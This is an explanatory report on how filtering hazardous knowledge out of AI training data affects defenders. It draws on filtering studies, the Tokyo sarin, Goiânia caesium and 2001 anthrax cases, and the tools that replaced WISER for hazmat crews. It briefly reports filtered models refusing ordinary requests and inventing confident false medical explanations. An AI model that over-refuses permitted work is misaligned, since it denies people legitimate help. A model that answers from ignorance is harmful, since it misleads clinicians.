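# What defenders can use instead when general AI models lack hazard knowledge

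## What hazard filtering removes and what would count as a substitute

Hazard filtering removes documents about dangerous pathogens, poisons, radioactive materials or cyberattacks from the text used to train an AI language model. Developers do this so that the model never learns the material and cannot pass it to an attacker. Much of that knowledge also protects people. Doctors need it to recognise nerve-agent poisoning, fire crews to judge how far back to stand from a leaking tank, and system administrators to tell an intrusion from an ordinary fault. Hazard knowledge is knowledge that can be used to protect people or to harm them, and a defender is anyone who uses it to prevent, detect, treat or repair harm.

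A defender who asks a filtered model (one whose training data was filtered to remove hazardous information) about a poison may get nothing useful. The defender will then need a substitute, which could be a handbook, a database, a specialist's advice by telephone, or another AI model. How much the substitute has to supply depends on what the filter removed, and there is little public information about that.

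### How a model learns and how a filter works

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In this stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. This repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens. After training on enough pages about pesticide poisoning, the model assigns a high probability to "atropine" as the continuation of "the antidote is", and in that sense its parameters store that fact. If those pages are missing, training doesn't shift the parameters toward that answer.

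A filter removes documents from the training data before pretraining begins. The most fully documented filter comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026), a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the first stage, the researchers had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on biology that might bear on weapons, and kept 6,178 of the terms as a blocklist. A text search then flagged every document containing two or more of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer and stayed in. In the second stage, a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, estimated the probability that each flagged document contained the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers removed those that scored above a chosen cut-off. The full procedure added less than 1% to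 the computation used in training, which partly explains its appeal.

### Refusal and unlearning

Unlike filtering, refusal training happens after pretraining. Developers train the model on example conversations, some of which show it declining dangerous requests. Many also run a separate classifier that blocks certain exchanges. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model's parameters throughout. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the model learns to give hazardous answers after a special marker that only the operator's software can write, and to refuse whenever the marker is absent.

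Unlearning also starts from a model that already has the knowledge. Developers adjust the parameters afterwards to suppress it, and the suppression tends to be shallow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with a leading unlearning method on models of 1.8 billion parameters. Restoring the lost knowledge took 13 times as much retraining text with their most thorough filter as with unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that retraining on general Wikipedia text, with no hazardous material in it, quickly undid circuit breaking, a related way of suppressing knowledge after training, while their filtered models stayed ignorant. (Other researchers confine hazard knowledge to a part of the model that a developer can cut out before release.)

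That durability matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and train the model to stop refusing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing a model's weights.

A defender who gets a refusal can turn to another source at once, but it can be harder to notice when a model answers from ignorance. Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a stand-in for weapons text, because their models were too small to show any dangerous skill. The filtered models scored around chance on medical licensing questions. Asked everyday health questions, they sometimes produced gibberish and sometimes fluent falsehoods, such as offering cancer and heart disease as explanations for dry lips. Developers can partly fix this by training a filtered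 model to refuse questions on the missing subject. When the filter had blanked out individual tokens, the model learned to refuse medical questions twice as readily as an unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary requests more often. When the filter had dropped whole documents, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A defender therefore can't tell from a refusal alone whether the model had the knowledge to answer.

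### Two public experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training data, so differences in what they knew came from the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms. This eliminated 8.42% of pretraining documents, roughly 35 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final phase of training on higher-quality text.

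The researchers then tested the models closed-book, from memory alone. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that they call a proxy for biothreat knowledge. The questions cover biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Many can be answered without knowing the biology (always picking the longest option scores 46%), so the researchers removed 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Averaged over the two versions, the unfiltered model scored 39.66% and the strongly filtered one 29.90%, where guessing would give 25%. In the second version, the filtered model scored at chance. Filtering barely changed the average score on four general tests, which was 56.05% without it and 55.53% with it.

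The general scores are less reassuring for a doctor than for a developer. Three of the four tests cover physical common sense, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing the likely continuation of everyday scenes. Only the fourth, MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, includes medicine, and the strongly filtered model's overall MMLU score fell from 44.92% to 43.21%. A model could lose most of its knowledge about treating botulism without noticeably changing that average. The researchers also kept the models weak by design, training them only until they passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions.

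Anthropic's own experiment, published in August 2025, had a wider target, covering text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of identifying such text and chose a small language model trained on labelled examples. They pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data of the same size, and reported that filtering cut harmful knowledge by 33%. That figure is the relative drop in how far the models scored above chance on WMDP questions. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The same calculation using the averages in *Deep Ignorance* gives a reduction of about two-thirds, though the questions and models differ too much for a close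 comparison.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology at the filtering cut-off they chose. They observed that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, which toxicologists and infection-control nurses rely on.

Both experiments used models much smaller than the ones people consult now, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models seems to grow with size. Rathi and Radford's largest model, with the most thorough filter, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering set their smaller models back less. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models that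 learn from protein sequences instead of text. A large model trained on strictly filtered data may therefore fall further short of its unfiltered counterpart than the 2025 results suggest.

### Which released models have gone through a filter

The clearest case among general models is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. It separately trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), reports that OpenAI also roughly halved several biology-related datasets. This matters to defenders because shrinking a whole dataset removes harmless biology too.

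Even so, the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations. Its knowledge of everyday medicine evidently survived the filtering. But the score is little evidence of how well it handles rare poisonings or unusual infections, and without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can measure what the model lost.

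Two specialised biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were also trained on data that excluded certain viruses. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma among the general models whose makers filter training data, and Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. The scope of this filtering varies a good deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", but the categories it names are personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and it leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's Transparency Hub mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", so it is unclear whether Anthropic removed hazard knowledge.

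No company has published a list of what it removed. EleutherAI notes in its blog post on *Deep Ignorance* that developers who report filtering don't describe their methods, how much data they discard, or how filtering affects what the model can do. "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything," Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Fortune's Sharon Goldman in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). She gave competition and fear of copyright claims as the reasons. What a defender loses with a particular commercial model can therefore only be inferred from the filter's stated target and the few public experiments. The inference is even weaker for cyberattacks, because the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic have described target CBRN material.

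### What a broad filter catches and a narrow one can spare

The open experiments show how filtering can remove protective text. A random sample of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine" and "virological surveillance". The strong filter removes any document with two blocklisted terms, without further review, so it would remove a health department's bulletin on flu vaccination and virus monitoring that used both. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

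Adding the classifier has limited benefit because the researchers set its cut-off very low, removing a document if any portion scored above roughly 1%. The two-stage filter still removed, for example, a Wikipedia entry on combining antibiotics against resistant bacteria and a study of blood markers in hepatitis B patients, both of which a clinician might want in a model's training data. It also removed an oil-market report that mentions the Omicron variant and an article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high rate of such errors and that they chose to over-filter.

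With the cut-off at 50%, the same two stages removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about 4 million instead of 35 million. A narrow filter like this leaves most text on treatment and detection in place, but it also lets through more of what it was meant to stop. Rathi and Radford's filter can remove a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and keep the rest of the page. For the same loss of medical knowledge, it preserved more of the neighbouring biology than a filter that drops whole documents. A defender's loss therefore depends at least as much on how broadly developers choose to filter as on whether they filter at all.

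### Counterfactual loss and five tests of a substitute

Missing text does not translate directly into harm. What counts is the counterfactual loss: how much worse a defender does with a filtered model and the best available substitute than with an unfiltered model. In symbols,

loss = R(unfiltered model) − R(filtered model + best available substitute),

where R is whatever result matters in the case at hand, such as the share of patients who get the right antidote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency doctor would identify the class of poison in eight cases out of ten with an unfiltered model, in three with a filtered model alone, and in seven with a filtered model and a call to a poison centre. The loss is one case in ten. Without the telephone line it would be five.

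Under this definition, the loss can be zero or even negative if the unfiltered model would have given a wrong answer. The definition also assumes that defenders still use the filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still reason about the relevant passage when they supplied it with each question, so a good document and a filtered model may together make up the substitute.

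"Available" is the hard word in the formula. A source may exist and still be of no use to the person who needs it, above all to a frontline responder, a defender who meets the hazard first and is seldom a specialist in it. Five questions sort the usable from the merely existing:

1. Does it contain the answer? A guide to chemical spills may give the evacuation distance for a substance and nothing about the dose of an antidote for a child.
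2. Can this person get in? Subscriptions, professional registration, identity checks and a dead mobile network all keep people out.
3. Does it answer in time? The clock includes finding the source, logging in and waiting on hold. A patient who has stopped breathing allows minutes, while a health department tracing an outbreak may have days.
4. Can this person interpret it? Many references assume that the reader can already recognise a toxidrome, a pattern of symptoms that points to a class of poison before anyone knows the exact substance. A volunteer firefighter usually cannot, and a text in a foreign language defeats specialists too.
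5. Will it still be maintained next year? Treatments change and new substances appear. A reference needs editors and someone to pay them, and an app can go on displaying old advice long after its publisher has stopped checking it.

A substitute has to satisfy the first four questions for the same person in the same emergency. If the night nurse has no login for an excellent database, that nurse has only the filtered model. The fifth question, whether anyone maintains the source, matters later. An unmaintained source can work well until its advice is out of date, and the user may have no way of noticing.

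## Tokyo 1995, Goiânia 1987 and the anthrax letters of 2001: responders who did not know the agent

Defenders lacked hazard knowledge long before anyone filtered it out of a language model. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. In 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic, and in 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. Each time, doctors treated patients for hours or days without knowing what had made them ill. The records show fairly precisely where the missing knowledge eventually came from.

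A doctor in that position may not suspect a hazard at all, because the illness looks like something common and nobody considers poison, radiation or a rare infection. A doctor who does suspect a hazard may be unable to identify it, and one who knows what it is may not know the treatment. A source that helps with one of these three gaps can be useless for another.

### Tokyo, March 1995

Members of the cult released the sarin at about 8 a.m. on 20 March, in carriages on three subway lines. The attack killed 14 people (older counts give 13) and injured more than 6,000. St Luke's International Hospital is about 400 metres from Tsukiji subway station. At 8:16 the Tokyo Fire Department told the hospital there had been an explosion on the subway, according to *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack*, an interview with Tetsu Okumura, who was working in the emergency room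 that day. But the people who came in on foot, by taxi and by ambulance said they couldn't breathe or that their eyes hurt. Some were in cardiac arrest.

Sarin blocks acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that breaks down a chemical that nerves use to signal muscles and glands. The chemical builds up, the pupils shrink to pinpoints, the airways fill with fluid and the breathing muscles can fail. Atropine counters part of this by blocking the chemical's effect on the glands, airways and heart. Some common insecticides block the same enzyme, so a doctor who has treated poisoning by one of them has seen similar symptoms.

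The doctors at St Luke's did not recognise the symptoms when the first ambulances arrived, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims*. A hospital official told the newspaper that few of the younger doctors had even heard of nerve gas. Nobuo Yanagisawa, a doctor at Shinshu University Hospital in Matsumoto, had treated some of the victims when the cult released sarin in that city on 27 June 1994. *Clinical features on nerve gas terrorism in Matsumoto* reports that about 600 people were exposed, 58 were admitted to hospital and seven died (later counts give eight). The most common sign was pinpoint pupils. Yanagisawa telephoned St Luke's to explain the treatment, and the staff quickly began giving atropine to hundreds of people in the hallways and waiting rooms.

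The hospital saw 641 victims that day. Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues report in *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway* that five of them arrived in cardiac or respiratory arrest. Two of the five died and three recovered completely. Another 106 patients stayed in hospital with mild to moderate symptoms. A faster diagnosis at the hospital might not have saved the two who died, since they were already in arrest when they arrived.

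The harm to staff is easier to see. At a university hospital elsewhere in the city, 13 of the 15 doctors who treated victims in the emergency room noticed symptoms of their own while resuscitating two patients who were giving off vapour, according to *Secondary exposure of medical staff to sarin vapor in the emergency room* (1995). Six of the doctors needed atropine. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a later review, adds that the staff there waited six hours for confirmation that the poison was sarin. Ambulance crews were affected in larger numbers. *Nerve Agent MCI*, an account by the training company Crisis Medicine, says that 9.9% of 1,364 crew members had symptoms and that crews were then ordered to drive with the windows open.

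In *The Tokyo subway sarin attack* (1998), the St Luke's doctors said that every Japanese hospital should prepare a decontamination area, keep protective suits and masks, and plan ventilation for its emergency department. A later paper, by Okumura, Hisaoka and colleagues (2005), called for a system to summarise, evaluate and distribute information on poisons. In 1995 St Luke's had depended on a telephone call from a doctor in another city who happened to have seen the same poisoning nine months earlier.

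### Goiânia, September 1987

In Tokyo hundreds of people fell ill at once, which nobody could mistake for ordinary sickness. In Goiânia the patients came in one or two at a time, and about two weeks passed before any doctor thought of radiation.

In late 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic moved out of its building and left behind a treatment machine. The machine contained caesium-137, a radioactive material, as a salt that dissolves and spreads easily. The International Atomic Energy Agency reconstructed what followed in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), which identifies people only by their initials.

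By 13 September 1987 two men looking for scrap had prised out the part that held the source and taken it to one man's house in a wheelbarrow. Both were vomiting that day and blamed something they had eaten. One developed a swollen hand and went for medical help on the 15th. He was diagnosed with an allergic reaction to bad food and stayed at home for a week on medical advice.

His friend kept working on the part under a mango tree in the garden, and punctured the capsule with a screwdriver. On the 18th he sold the pieces to the manager of a junkyard, who noticed that night that the powder inside glowed blue. The manager invited neighbours and relatives to see it and gave some of them fragments the size of rice grains. Some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The manager's wife then fell ill, and São Lucas Hospital sent her home with the same food allergy diagnosis.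 The first patient, by now in another hospital, had visible radiation burns. Doctors mistook the burns for a symptom of a disease and transferred him to the city's Tropical Diseases Hospital.

The manager's wife was the first to connect the illnesses with the powder. On 28 September she and an employee put the remains of the source in a bag, took it by bus to the public health department, and told a doctor there that it was "killing her family". The doctor left the bag on his desk for some time before moving it to a chair in the courtyard, and received a substantial radiation dose. Meanwhile the woman and the employee went to a health centre, where the first diagnosis was a tropical disease.

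That same day, a doctor at the Tropical Diseases Hospital began to suspect that radiation had caused his patients' skin lesions. He contacted a colleague who also ran the local Toxicological Information Centre. The public health doctor had already contacted this colleague about the strange bag, which he thought might hold pieces of X-ray equipment. Now aware of both the lesions and the bag, the doctors asked an official at the state environment department for help. The official knew of a medical physicist, W.F., who happened to be visiting the city.

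W.F. got the call at 8 a.m. on the 29th. He borrowed a radiation meter from a government office that prospected for uranium and switched it on while still some distance from the health department. The needle went to the end of the scale whichever way he pointed it. He assumed the meter was broken and went back for another. He arrived with the second meter at 10:20, just in time to talk the fire brigade out of throwing the source into a river. By early afternoon he had persuaded people to leave both the health department and the junkyard, and was trying to convince state officials that the danger was real.

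Identifying the source then took less than a day. The former director of Brazil's radiation protection institute reasoned that cobalt, a metal, could not have spread so easily, so the source was probably a caesium salt. He received word by 9 a.m. on the 30th that it was caesium.

Nobody at the general hospital in Goiânia had training in treating contaminated patients, and the IAEA records that patients there were left unattended until two specialists arrived. The specialists worked from a published American guide to managing people contaminated with radioactive material. One of the physicians sent from Rio de Janeiro had finished three months of study on radiation accidents only months before. The doctors gave the patients Prussian blue, a drug that binds caesium in the gut so the body clears it faster, and sent to West Germany for more because they expected Brazil's stock to run out. The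 drug worked very well. The doctors also tried a new hormone-like drug for bone-marrow failure on eight patients, four of whom died. The IAEA calls the results questionable, so even the specialists had no settled answer on how to treat bone-marrow failure.

The four people who died were the manager's wife, his six-year-old niece and two of his employees. They came into contact with the source only after the sale on 18 September, three days after the first patient sought medical help. A correct diagnosis on the 15th might therefore have saved all four, if whoever made it had also found out about the object under the mango tree. Monitoring teams later found contamination on or inside 249 people.

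### The anthrax letters, October 2001

In two cases from the anthrax attacks, less than three weeks apart, doctors suspected the disease very quickly in one and fatally failed to suspect it in the other. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of grazing animals. The most dangerous form in people comes from inhaling the spores and begins with fever, tiredness and often vomiting, much like flu or a stomach infection. American doctors had reported only 18 cases of this form in the twentieth century, the last in 1976.

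Robert Stevens, a 63-year-old photo editor at a tabloid newspaper, reached a hospital in Lantana, Florida, at 2:15 a.m. on 2 October 2001, feverish and confused. The Seattle Times' *How Florida doctors diagnosed anthrax* (2001) recounts the case. The doctor on duty diagnosed bacterial meningitis, which was right but incomplete, and gave antibiotics. About five hours later, another doctor drew cloudy fluid from Stevens's spine. A Gram stain, which sorts bacteria by colour, showed blue rectangular rods under the microscope. These suggested the bacillus family, which includes anthrax and about 50 other possibilities.

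Larry Bush, an infectious-disease specialist, had looked at the slide by 8:15 and told a technologist, "This could be anthrax." Kaye and Bush recall in *Anthrax* (2018) that he recognized it because he had the old-fashioned habit of examining the stain himself. He was also thinking about terrorism, three weeks after the September 11 attacks and in a county where some of the suspected hijackers had taken flying lessons. By 3 p.m. a regional laboratory had narrowed the 50 possibilities to about half a dozen. Confirmation came at 8:20 a.m. on 4 October, 54 hours after Stevens arrived and the day before he died.

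The identification came too late for Stevens, but it helped others. A mailroom worker at the same company had been in a Miami hospital since 1 October with what looked like pneumonia. His doctor reported him to the health authorities on the day the laboratory confirmed Stevens's infection, and he survived. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) describes how investigators then traced the spores to the company's mail and recommended preventive antibiotics to 1,114 people who had spent time in the building.

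Postal workers did not get the same protection. On 15 October staff in a Senate office in Washington opened a letter full of spores that had passed through the Brentwood mail centre, where about 2,500 people worked. *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), an investigation by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains why Brentwood stayed open for six more days. No postal worker had fallen ill after the earlier letters to Florida and New York. The envelopes were taped shut, and the available science suggested that too few spores could leak out to cause the inhaled form of the disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, therefore advised that the risk was minimal. In New Jersey, where the letters had entered the post, the state epidemiologist told workers that the chance of infection from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal".

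Two Brentwood men died after doctors had seen them and sent them home. One, aged 55, visited his own doctor on 18 October with a fever and a cough. The doctor diagnosed a viral illness and prescribed no antibiotics, and the man died three days later. The other, Joseph Curseen, went to a Maryland emergency department early on 21 October with stomach pain and vomiting, the day after he had fainted in church. The doctor read his chest X-ray as normal, gave him fluids for gastroenteritis and sent him home. Venkat Mani, the hospital's head of infectious disease, said in the PBS interview *Dr. Venkat Mani* that the chart had no note of Curseen's occupation, and that nobody took a blood culture because he did not seem to have a bacterial infection. Curseen came back in shock the next morning, this time explaining where he worked, and died about six hours later.

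On 24 October, two days after Curseen's death, a mail handler for the State Department came to an emergency room with fever and vomiting. The doctors again suspected a virus, but by then they knew about Brentwood, so they took blood cultures and prescribed an antibiotic before letting him go. The cultures grew bacteria within 17 hours, the hospital called him back, and he survived.

*Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax* (2001), the CDC's account of the first ten patients with the inhaled form, suggests how much delayed treatment mattered. Six patients received an effective antibiotic on the day they first sought care, and all survived. The other four received one only when they were severely ill, and all died. Ten patients is a small sample, and better general care or differences between patients may explain part of the contrast. But the two Brentwood men who died had also sought care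 early, while their symptoms were still mild.

Some of the knowledge that would have changed the advice existed, but it was scattered, and a CDC official later told Congress that the agency "clearly did not know what we did not know". On 19 October an army laboratory told the FBI that particles in the Senate letter were as small as one micron, a thousandth of a millimetre. On the 23rd the FBI learned that envelopes of that type had pores up to 50 microns wide. According to the GAO's timeline, the CDC's liaison officer heard about a further set of army results only on the 24th, three days after Brentwood had closed. In September 2001 Canadian defence researchers had reported an experiment with threat letters in which they noticed spores escaping from openings but didn't measure the leak. Relias Media's *Winds of war* reports that the CDC was apparently unaware of that work, and it's impossible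 to say whether it would have changed the decision.

Doctors shared what they learned as fast as they could. Within a week of Curseen's death, a colleague of Mani's flew to San Francisco to present his case at a national meeting. *Death Due to Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax* (Borio, Frank and colleagues, 2001), the written report on the two Brentwood men, appeared in a medical journal on 28 November, more than a month after they died. The CDC afterwards began building databases of information and expertise on likely biological weapons, according to GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003).

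### What a book, a telephone or a model could have supplied

Doctors had no language model to consult during these incidents, so any comparison with one is conjecture. The judgements in this table assume models as capable as those of 2026 but trained only on material published by the date of each incident. They also assume a filter broad enough to cover chemical, biological and radiological hazards.

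| Source | Suspecting the hazard | Identifying it | Treating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference book | Little, because the reader needs a reason to open it | Explains which test to run and how to read it | Good, once the reader has a name or a class of poison |
| Specialist's telephone number | Some, if odd reports from several callers reach one person | Good, because the specialist can arrange tests and bring instruments | Good, if somebody answers in time |
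| Unfiltered model | Possibly good, if the user mentions the telling detail | As for a book, but faster | Good, with some risk of error |
| Filtered model | Poor, and it may suggest a common illness instead | Poor on the hazard itself, fair on general laboratory methods | Poor, unless the user supplies the text |

The four sources differ most on suspicion. Brazil's nuclear energy commission already had a nominated emergency coordinator who could be reached by telephone, and W.F. and the state officials reached him on the afternoon of 29 September. The number had been available throughout the previous two weeks, but nobody in Goiânia had a reason to call it. Similarly, the American guide to contaminated patients had existed since 1980, but it could not help a doctor who thought he was seeing a food allergy.

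A model might have helped earlier because people also consult it about ordinary cases. Suppose a doctor in Goiânia had described the case to a model on 23 September: vomiting, then a swollen hand, then burns, in a man who had just taken apart a machine from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic. An unfiltered model would very probably have raised radiation injury. A model trained without text on radiation sickness might well have repeated what the doctors already believed, since an allergy or a tropical disease would be a plausible answer without that knowledge. In experiments by Rathi and Radford, models without medical knowledge gave fluent but false explanations for everyday symptoms. Of the three incidents, Goiânia is therefore the one where filtering could have done the most harm. The harm depends on the filter's scope, however. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built covered only biology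 and would have left most knowledge of radiation in place. Radiation burns are also a familiar side effect of cancer treatment, and a carefully targeted filter could leave that text in the training data.

All this assumes that the doctor knew about the machine. Given only the vomiting, an unfiltered model would have been unlikely to mention radiation. It would also have been unlikely to mention anthrax for Curseen, whose chart did not give his job. Even if the emergency doctor had typed in "postal worker", a model trained on the science of the time would probably have repeated the mistaken belief that sealed envelopes were safe. Filtering would have made little or no difference to Curseen in that case, because the literature didn't contain the fact that mattered. A telephone call from the army laboratory to the CDC might have helped more than any model.

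A model also should not raise rare hazards too often. Florida's state laboratories received 293 patient samples in 2001 to rule out anthrax, and found it in none. If a model suggested anthrax for every fever, doctors would soon ignore it. It would be more useful to ask what the patient does for a living, what they have handled lately, and whether anyone around them is ill. Those questions come from general medicine, and a filtered model could ask them as well as an unfiltered one.

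Identification depended on instruments. Bush needed a microscope and then two laboratories, and W.F. needed a meter, which he had to borrow. A doctor in Lantana could have learned from a book or a model what blue rods in spinal fluid might mean, but neither could have replaced the instruments and laboratories. Specialists reached by telephone had a practical advantage over both, because the Brazilian coordinator could send people with equipment and the Florida health director could get a sample to the state laboratory.

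Once responders knew the agent, a book would have guided treatment nearly as well as an expert. Medical references already described atropine for nerve agents and antibiotics for anthrax, and Yanagisawa's call mattered mainly because it told the staff at St Luke's which agent to look up. A filtered model's usefulness would have depended on how much the filter had removed. Advice on insecticide poisoning also includes atropine and is common in medical text, so a narrow filter might have left enough to help a doctor who described pinpoint pupils and failing breathing, but a broad one might have removed it. Identification could still change the choice of drug. The first antibiotic that Stevens received belongs to a family that doctors should not use for anthrax, because the bacterium makes an enzyme that disables those drugs.

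Some protective steps don't require identifying the agent. The doctors at the Tokyo university hospital worked for six hours without a confirmed name for the poison, but they could have removed patients' clothing outside and opened the windows, precautions that suit any unknown vapour. They could have got that advice from any of the four sources, including a filtered model, if someone had thought to ask before the first patient arrived.

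## The closing of WISER and the reference tools that hazmat crews have left

WISER, the Wireless Information System for Emergency Responders, was a free, portable program that helped American hazmat crews work out what they were facing when dangerous substances leaked or spilled. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) introduced it in 2004 and withdrew it on 28 February 2023. The withdrawal had nothing to do with AI, but it left crews in much the same position as a defender with a filtered model. They had lost a familiar reference tool and had to piece together answers from other sources.

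### What WISER did

WISER held information on handling chemical, biological and radiological incidents and included a tool for identifying unknown chemicals, according to Love, Arnesen and colleagues (2014), in *National Library of Medicine Disaster Information Management Research Center*. A crew with an unlabelled drum entered what it could observe: whether the substance was a solid, liquid or gas, its colour and smell, and the symptoms of anyone exposed. With each observation, the program removed substances that didn't match. A colourless gas with a sharp smell that burned people's eyes would leave ammonia and several others. A detector reading or a bystander's remark might then identify the substance.

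The crew could then open the record for the most likely candidate. Each record covered chemical and physical properties, health effects, emergency treatment, protective equipment and firefighting procedures, according to an earlier article of the same name, *National Library of Medicine Disaster Information Management Research Center*. An officer setting up a cordon and a paramedic treating a casualty could use the same program. The program had nearly 34,000 subscribers at the time of that article.

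WISER's records came from the National Library of Medicine (NLM) Hazardous Substances Data Bank, which covered more than 4,800 chemicals in the mid-2000s. *Review of Fish Bioaccumulation Databases Used to Identify Persistent, Bioaccumulative, Toxic Substances* notes that a panel of toxicologists and other scientists reviewed the data bank's contents. WISER included the substances that crews were most likely to encounter. Most versions worked without an internet connection, but the BlackBerry version did not, according to NLM's *Download WISER* page, which also offered ready-made teaching materials for trainers.

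### The withdrawal and the replacements

NLM announced the closure five weeks ahead in the NLM Technical Bulletin's *WISER to be Discontinued* (2023), describing it as part of an effort to "align and consolidate" its health information. Copies already on phones and computers would keep working, but NLM would no longer update their data.

NLM had already retired TOXMAP, its map of toxic releases from factories, in 2019. WISER closed even though the centre running it had once had political support. Love and colleagues quote a Senate committee that praised the centre's tools for emergency responders about a decade before the closure.

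The underlying data is still available, and anyone can look up a chemical in PubChem, a public database that NLM also runs. But a chemical database is most useful to someone who already knows the chemical's name. For WISER's other functions, the bulletin pointed to other public tools, six of which matter most to crews and medics.

| Tool | Main users | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Guidebook | The first crew at a transport accident | Basic precautions, and distances for keeping people away |
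| CAMEO Chemicals | Hazmat teams and emergency planners | Chemical datasheets, a map of the Guidebook's distances, and likely reactions between substances |
| CHEMM (Chemical Hazards Emergency Medical Management) | Ambulance crews, hospitals and planners | Care for many victims of a chemical release, and a tool that suggests a toxidrome |
| REMM (Radiation Emergency Medical Management) | Doctors and nurses | Diagnosis and treatment of radiation injuries |
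| NIOSH Pocket Guide | Workplace safety staff and hazmat teams | Exposure limits, symptoms and protective equipment for industrial chemicals |
| Chemical Companion | Hazmat teams | Chemical data and decision support on a tablet or computer |

Two of these, Chemical Companion and CHEMM's toxidrome tool, come closest to WISER's identification tool. A crew could easily miss Chemical Companion because CHEMM's *Alternative Resources*, a similar list for former WISER users, leaves it out. The toxidrome tool suggests a class of poison based on a patient's signs, such as pupil size and breathing. Knowing the class is often enough to choose an antidote. With a tool like this, the doctors at St Luke's in 1995 might have known from pinpoint pupils to give atropine, without waiting for a telephone call. However, the tool can't help a crew identify what is leaking from a drum if nobody is ill yet.

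### Looking up a tank marked UN 1005

The most widely used of the six is the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024), written with the Canadian and Mexican governments for the first people to reach a transport accident. A tank leaking on a road might be marked 1005, the United Nations code for pure (anhydrous) ammonia.

1. The crew stops upwind and uphill, and reads the number through binoculars. It appears on the diamond-shaped warning placard or on an orange panel beside it.
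2. In the yellow pages, which list substances by number, 1005 leads to ammonia and to Guide 125. Green highlighting shows that the gas is toxic to inhale and that the crew will also need the green tables near the back.
3. Guide 125 covers toxic and corrosive gases as a group. Its first precaution is to keep people at least 100 metres away in all directions. Anyone going closer needs breathing apparatus with its own air supply, since ordinary firefighting clothing gives only limited protection against chemicals. The crew can use water spray to reduce the vapour but should not aim water at the leak itself.
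4. If there is no fire, Table 1 gives distances for the particular substance. For a small ammonia spill, up to 208 litres, the crew isolates 30 metres in all directions and protects people for a tenth of a mile (about 160 metres) downwind, by evacuating them or keeping them indoors.
5. For a larger spill, Table 1 refers the reader to Table 3, which sorts the distances by container, time of day and wind.

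These are the figures from Table 3 for light and strong winds:

| Container | Isolate in all directions | Downwind by day, light wind | By day, strong wind | By night, light wind | By night, strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail tank car | 300 m | 1.6 km | 1.0 km | 4.1 km | 1.3 km |
| Road tanker | 150 m | 0.8 km | 0.4 km | 1.8 km | 0.6 km |
| Farm nurse tank | 60 m | 0.5 km | 0.3 km | 1.4 km | 0.3 km |
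| Several small cylinders | 30 m | 0.3 km | 0.1 km | 0.7 km | 0.2 km |

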